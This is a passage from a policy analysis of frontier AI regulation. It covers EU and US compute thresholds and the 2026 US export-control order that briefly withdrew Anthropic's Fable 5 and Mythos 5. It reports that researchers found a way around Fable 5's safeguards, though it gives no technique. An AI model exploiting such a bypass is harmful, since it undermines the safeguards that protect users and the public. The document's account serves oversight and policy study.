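| Epoch AI's list, to about mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts are medians, and the ranges in brackets come from Epoch's cautious and aggressive scenarios for investment and competition. For 10^25 at the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning give a range of 103 to 306. The two forecasts for 10^26 around the start of 2027 are close, but they may not cover the same set of models. Epoch includes only "notable" models, and it counts several models built on one original training run as one. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher number.

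Epoch's list ends too early to test either forecast, and the newer evidence is mixed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. However, the largest run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is barely more than Grok-3's, while fivefold yearly growth would have produced a run of about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A forum estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, less than a third of the projected figure. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed, or developers are not disclosing them.

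Secrecy would make it hard for anyone outside government to check compliance. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When it infers computation from a model's test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and about a third of the listed models are within roughly that factor of the 10^25 threshold. The EU can at least demand the real figures from a developer.

Covering more models tightens a rule only if someone can enforce it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began. On Kumar and Manning's medians, that would mean about two covered models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028. Not every model needs a fresh evaluation, and the EU can hire more staff. But if the unit stayed the same size, growth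 in computation would bring more models under the law while making each check more superficial.

### Computation the thresholds miss

When the EU set its computation threshold, developers put most of their computation into pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They have since moved a good deal of it to later stages, called post-training, which include reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

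California and the EU both count this computation in the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by moving work from one stage to the next. But the total can fall while the model improves. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold of 10^26, and GPT-5 used less. If that estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's main new model of 2025, may not have counted as a frontier model under a law meant for such models. The estimate could easily be wrong, since an error of the usual size would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline.

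The count of training computation excludes computation at the time of use. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and its results improve with more computation. Two copies of the same model, with the same training total, can therefore differ in ability if one uses more computation to answer. Epoch declined to infer the training computation of OpenAI's o1 from its scores because some of the performance came from computation during use. Regulators, conversely, can no longer assume that a model with a modest training total has modest abilities.

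Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that thresholds eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, and that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the companies instead, including all their models and their internal practices. The American state laws go partway towards this with their $500 million revenue test. But a company still has to train a model above 10^26 FLOP to qualify, and a small firm with an efficient and dangerous model would fall below both thresholds. Regulating companies would cover OpenAI's smaller models more reliably than the models of an unknown newcomer.

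### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, an amendment to a technical part of a law that the Commission adopts itself, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Article 51 requires the Commission to make these changes when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after gains in algorithms or hardware, but the Commission has a lot of room to decide when a change is necessary.

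The Commission seems to have used its leeway to wait, and the threshold appears not to have changed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission appointed its panel of independent scientists only in June, and the panel discussed its first areas of work on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations and several kinds of risk, but not the threshold.

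California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to change them. New York's new office can write rules, but the threshold is part of the statute, so changing it would normally need a vote too. The annual reports in New York and Illinois could prompt such a vote. None of the three states has had much time to reconsider yet.

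These clauses would probably loosen the rules if anyone used them. California's department has to consider how to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances. Lowering it would cover more of the models that escape the rules because of efficiency gains, but also many harmless ones. Developers, rather than advocates of limits, therefore need an amendment. The Commission's inaction has so far kept coverage broad, but nothing suggests that advocates of limits caused that inaction.

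A legislature could avoid repeated updates by tying the threshold to the largest training run, much as some laws tie the minimum wage to inflation. Kumar and Manning found that a rule of this kind would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But models with a given level of capability would fall outside the rule sooner than under a fixed threshold. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when Grok-3 was the largest, and a new model the size of GPT-4.5 would have been above it. If the largest run were 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26 and the same model would be well below it. Whether the rule covered a developer would also depend on what its rivals did, which conflicts with California's instruction to favour definitions that developers can apply before they start training.

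Updating a number also helps little once it measures the wrong thing. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) points out that the EU's original 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care or policing. ChatGPT fitted no single purpose, so the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models, which it could do only because the act had not yet passed. Schrepel thinks the delegated acts and review clauses in EU digital laws still assume fairly predictable technological change. Article 51 is more adaptable than he might expect, since the Commission can add indicators and designate individual models, but California's department would need new legislation to do either.

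### The Digital Omnibus

The EU did postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or lending, through a 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for these systems. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One standard appeared in October 2026.

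The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. It also added new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

The postponement was revision, because legislators openly changed the text. The National Law Review called it the act's first substantive amendment. The two years before it looked more like drift, because the act stayed the same while the standards it relied on failed to appear. If legislators had done nothing, the rules would have applied with almost no standards to support them, and national authorities might have quietly left them unenforced. Companies would have felt much the same relief either way, so a rule's weak effect is not enough to distinguish drift from revision.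 The difference matters politically because revision required legislators to vote for the delay and gave opponents a proposal to attack.

Legislators amended the act through the Omnibus but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU threshold is about as clear a case of drift as frontier AI offers, because its text has stayed the same while measured computation and the number of covered models have grown, and calls for an update have failed. The drift may not last, since a legislature that can postpone major duties days before they apply could also raise a threshold if enough companies complained.

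### More models under the same duties

Drift has widened the EU rule because developers' growing spending takes them over a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold has this effect only where the regulated activity is growing towards it. For a developer that wants to reproduce an existing ability cheaply, the same threshold becomes easier to avoid each year. California's fixed fines also weaken as companies' revenue grows, while the EU's fines are a percentage of turnover and so rise with it. Employers had to reorganise their health plans to benefit from the ERISA clause, whereas an AI developer can drop below a threshold by becoming more efficient, which it would want to do anyway.

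Drift can bring more models under a rule, but it cannot make the rule's limits stronger. If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP goes from two to 81, California will receive many more reports but will have no more power to stop a release. In the EU, growth brings more models within the Commission's power to order a withdrawal, but it could not have created that power.

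## Export controls applied to AI models in 2026: a case study

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to in effect take two AI models off the market, without a new law from Congress. Export controls require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign places or people. Officials had applied these rules to computer chips for years, and now applied them to the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. They lifted the restriction 18 days later. This is the clearest case of conversion applied to frontier AI, though the two sides still dispute the facts and the law.

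### From chips to model weights

Export controls first affected AI through hardware. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department told the chip maker Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. In October the department published general rules on such chips and the machines that make them. Private letters often come before public rules in this field, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, but they do not stop an American company from releasing a model.

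In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to many countries. The rule also added model weights to the list of controlled technology, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold California later adopted. Adding this published entry to an existing list was layering. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

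Because of the repeal a year earlier, officials who wanted to restrict a model in 2026 had no general rule to apply, so they wrote to one company. According to Just Security, Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. This prompted President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government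 access to these models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received them.

An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

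Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law without breaking the order, although developers who had read it would hardly have expected this. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reads section 3(c) more broadly than its wording supports, as a ban on mandatory licensing, and considers the action against Anthropic ten days after the order to be the regime the president had ruled out.

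The order gave Commerce only a consultative role in the testing process, as the Brennan Center notes. Commerce then acted before the classified tests could have been ready.

### The withdrawal and the two accounts of its cause

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

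The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

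Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI until March. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. He said the failure could make a cyber weapon operable. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call"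 (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. At the end of the month, Anthropic published the results of its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

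Anthropic's version is better documented, but Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The government has published no evidence for its version. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, could have helped settle the dispute. But administration officials told it in June to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original failure is less likely to have been serious.

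The government still has a reasonable case even if Anthropic's test results are right. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. If someone managed to widen a gap in those safeguards, it might expose far more than a gap in a weak model's safeguards would. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it also expected someone to eventually find a method that worked broadly. How worried officials should have been depends on how soon that might happen, and neither side has published an estimate.

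It is also unclear whether Anthropic had the chance to avoid the order. In its two statements, Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim that it refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether the company had had that chance (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard.

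### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce usually controls a product by publishing a rule that describes it and lists the destinations to which exports need a licence. In an "is informed" letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment.

The letter also avoids several veto points. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

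Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered citizens of every foreign country, and Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models served. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging.

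Neither provision helps Commerce unless something has been exported. Fable 5 is a hosted model. It runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The legal dispute is mostly about whether this use counts as an export, and the answer may differ between groups of users.

Export law applies most clearly to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model's weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for this rule, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not affect the public, and it might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

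The argument is much weaker for ordinary users. Suppose a French engineer living in Chicago on a work visa asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet. She receives text but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of a technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with much effort.

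If the engineer asked the same question from Paris, the deemed export rule would not apply, and Commerce would have to show that something had left the country, though the weights had not. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not already cover it.

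Commerce has two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, allowing access might amount to releasing the model slowly. The essay responds that object code also allows slow and imperfect extraction, yet the regulations exclude it.

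Rozenshtein raises the second reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include certain tools for cyberattacks. This theory could justify a control on dangerous answers. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users. Whether it could show this depends on the disputed facts about the safeguards.

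Three days after the order, before its text was public, Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". The essay deserves more weight because it was written with the text available. Based on the published arguments, Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the order as it applied to ordinary users.

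### The lawsuit of 23 June

No court seems to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion, an Anthropic customer, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that federal law protects the model's output as "informational materials".

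Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week later, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. The court might dismiss the case because there is no longer an order to vacate. Legion could respond that Commerce can send another letter at any time, and that each one might expire before a judge could rule on it. The 2018 act makes such challenges harder because it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. Challengers mainly have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers.

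Courts eventually ruled on the new readings in the tobacco and greenhouse gas cases. Without a similar ruling on Commerce's reading of export law, officials can still threaten to use it.

### Restoration and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

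In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most powerful models, to tell officials quickly about significant safeguard failures, and to provide computing power for government research. Those promises could outlast the order, but they are voluntary.

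Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. A licensing agency would describe its work this way, but no published rule required approval of the model.

OpenAI then held back a model without any known legal order. On 26 June it gave a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 series to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. Two White House offices had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), but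 it was unclear how officials decided which customers were acceptable. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every later model. Kessler came close to saying so himself when a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the preview, so the talks began before Anthropic received its letter, and some kind of staged release might have happened anyway.

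### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It then briefed selected companies and decided not to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order had classified the testing process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework.

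People who attended the briefings disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, though officials told companies they were considering including them, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. It is unclear whether these limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's or both. If they apply to the developer's, the framework restricts in-house use, which none of the three state laws does.

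Secrecy may also keep companies out of a scheme that depends on volunteers. Firms that had not attended a briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

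On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its participants and its legal basis. It later sued for a faster answer because new models were already going through the review, as its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) explains. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

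### Conversion and what it left behind

The June order meets the test for conversion, because officials read an existing law in a new way and put that reading in a dated letter. Congress wrote the 2018 act to govern transfers of sensitive technology. Lutnick extended it to "the mere usage" of AI models, in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

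The order also imposed the third grade of limit, conditional release, because Anthropic needed a licence to offer either model to a foreign national. In practice, it temporarily banned Anthropic from offering them to anyone. It even cut off the company's own foreign employees, which release rules seldom do. But it did not prevent Anthropic from training another model.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
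|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter | Government request | Unpublished voluntary terms |
| Models covered | Closed models of at least 10^26 FLOP | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 series | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| What the developer needed | Licence to export the weights | Licence before any foreign national could use the model | Government approval of early customers | Nothing by law, but the government expects up to 30 days' access |
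| Known standard for approval | Partly | No | No | No |
| How long it lasted | Repealed before companies had to comply | 18 days | 12 days | In place since August 2026 |

The conversion was much faster than the one that produced greenhouse gas standards for cars, but much less durable. Lutnick's letter led to a worldwide withdrawal within a few hours, and he undid it with only two more letters. The car standards lasted about sixteen years, and an opposing administration had to follow a formal process to remove them.

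The informal practice that followed may matter more than the order. Developers of the most capable closed models now have good reason to show them to officials before release and wait for a reply. The framework is a new layer beside export law. It is voluntary, but companies have reason to cooperate because they could receive another letter. On this reading, the 18-day conversion strengthened a layer that has lasted much longer. This is an inference from the sequence of events and Kessler's remark, since the framework's terms and the list of companies that joined are secret.

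The case only slightly favours Hacker's predictions over Mahoney and Thelen's. The quick reversal could suggest that powerful opponents vetoed the new reading, but no public evidence shows that industry pressure ended the order, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards before it ended. Rozenshtein observes that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. An industry this large can therefore restrain officials without lobbying them, because they fear the economic damage of restricting it.

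This one case shows that an American administration can make a leading developer withdraw its best model within hours, without a vote, a hearing or a completed test, and the industry's wealth did not prevent it.

The case cannot show that the same method would work against the whole industry. Commerce restricted one company that was already in a dispute with the administration, while its competitors kept selling. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If it had tried to restrict them, the largest developers and their investors would have had a shared reason to sue, and they might well have won.

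The case also does not show that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have found the same flaws with other models during those 18 days. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for two weeks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

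### Secret discretion and the case for emergency powers

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation criticized the order, and much of the criticism was about the missing standard. Ball, who had earlier proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had created an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration itself. Without known requirements, a developer cannot test a model against the rule before release or tell investors whether it is likely to pass. It can only ask officials, so good relations with them become valuable.

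On 8 June, four days before the letter, Heath (2026) had similarly argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order rested on broad executive discretion and would bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

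The export order targeted Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the administration. In February and March 2026, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the government's record for those actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, though allies of the administration denied any connection with the earlier dispute. Given this history and the lack of a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce was responding to a dangerous model or punishing a company that had defied the government.

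Conner gives examples of how a president could abuse the same discretion. Officials might hold back one company's model and clear that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. Before an election, they might also secretly name one political party, but not the other, a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. R Street adds that every later administration will be able to use the precedent. People who want limits on AI also have reason to worry, because without a standard for using this power, officials can ignore a dangerous model as easily as they can stop a harmless one.

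Defenders of the government can answer that it needs a way to act quickly. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Lutnick wrote. If the model had given attackers a new weapon, a rule that took months to write would have come too late. Several critics accept this. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier.

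So the disagreement is mostly about the conditions attached to the power. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to give reasons within a few days, defend the decision in court and renew it or let it lapse. None of this would have delayed Lutnick's letter. Urgency can justify acting first and explaining later, but not withholding the reasons long after the emergency is over. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, noted on 13 July that the government had still issued no official notice of what had triggered the restrictions or why it had lifted them.

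A second reply is that a clumsy intervention may push Congress to replace it with something better. There is some evidence for this. Republicans and Democrats both signed the June letter to Lutnick and questioned Kessler in July, and members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Companies in entrenched industries rarely ask for binding rules, although Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law on terms that suited it.

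But officials who can already get what they want by letter or request have less reason to support a law that would restrict how they do it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Companies that have read the framework and get on well with the White House might also prefer it to a statute that applies equally to their competitors. The FDA's failed claim to authority over cigarettes did lead to a statute, but only after thirteen years.

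A published rule would be an earlier sign of progress than a statute. The four House members asked whether Commerce would turn its control into a general one through public rulemaking, and when. Commerce does not appear to have proposed such a rule by early December.

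## Legal analyses of other powers that could be reread to limit AI

Export law is one of many old statutes that American officials could apply to frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, sorts these statutes into eleven groups, with the most useful first. It concludes that the government could not create a complete system for tracking and licensing AI chips and the training and release of frontier models without a new law.

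The five most promising powers were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal money, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. By December 2026 the government had used or threatened to use all five on AI companies, though not always to limit AI.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to direct factories towards military production, and has since widened the act's meaning of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden used this power to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which people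 tried to make the model misbehave.

This was conversion, because officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence suppliers and the order turned it into a continuing reporting duty. Republican politicians and industry groups objected that the act was about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI thought this argument legally weak, although it found the peacetime use unusual. The courts never settled the matter, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a year after Commerce started collecting reports. California, New York and Illinois later wrote similar duties into statutes, which a new governor cannot revoke alone.

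Title I of the act goes much further, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could give scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the others to prioritize different work over training dangerous models. Either would restrict development itself, so this power could support a cap. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making anything.

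Section 708 may fit the situation in late 2026 better. It lets companies make a voluntary agreement with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying it out. The Institute suggests that such an agreement could pause or pace the growth of training runs. Companies could use the defence, because a September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, but Law360's headline on the request was *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Section 708 therefore offers a legal route, but only if the president approves an idea his administration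 has dismissed.

The act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any of these uses would depend on a later renewal.

### Emergency powers, contracts and consumer protection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's order invoked it to make cloud computing companies identify foreign customers and report those who might be training dangerous models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order. Treasury sanctions usually rest on the same act. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* recounts how the Treasury threatened sanctions in July 2026 during a dispute over a Chinese model.

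A president could go further and require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. This would be conditional release, but it wouldn't apply to a company that sold only to Americans. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about model outputs in its suit over the June 2026 export-control order.

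Federal contracts are a less drastic way to limit AI. The president can set purchasing rules that are reasonably related to economy and efficiency, a test that courts apply leniently. Federal contracts for refrigerators already include clauses on tracking ozone-depleting chemicals. A similar clause could require AI contractors to have advanced models reviewed before publishing them. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal business, unless the government also barred its contractors from dealing with companies that refused it. In early 2026, however, the administration used its purchasing power to oppose limits on AI when it stopped buying from Anthropic over the company's restrictions on government use.

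The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has already stretched this wording once, to sue companies that protected customers' data badly. Most settled by agreeing to better security and outside audits. In several cases, the companies also had to delete AI models built with illegally collected data. The Institute thought the FTC could use the same method to impose something like a licence on AI developers, one company at a time.

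In 2024 the FTC showed little sign of wanting this role, but that has changed. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and then told Anthropic executives to testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC has so far only sought information, but Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could force it to change the design of its models.

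| Power | Use on AI by December 2026 | Highest grade it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reporting duty, revoked in 2025 | Ban or cap | Nobody has allocated goods under it since the Cold War |
| Emergency economic powers | Proposed checks on cloud customers, threats of sanctions | Conditional release | Covers only dealings with foreigners |
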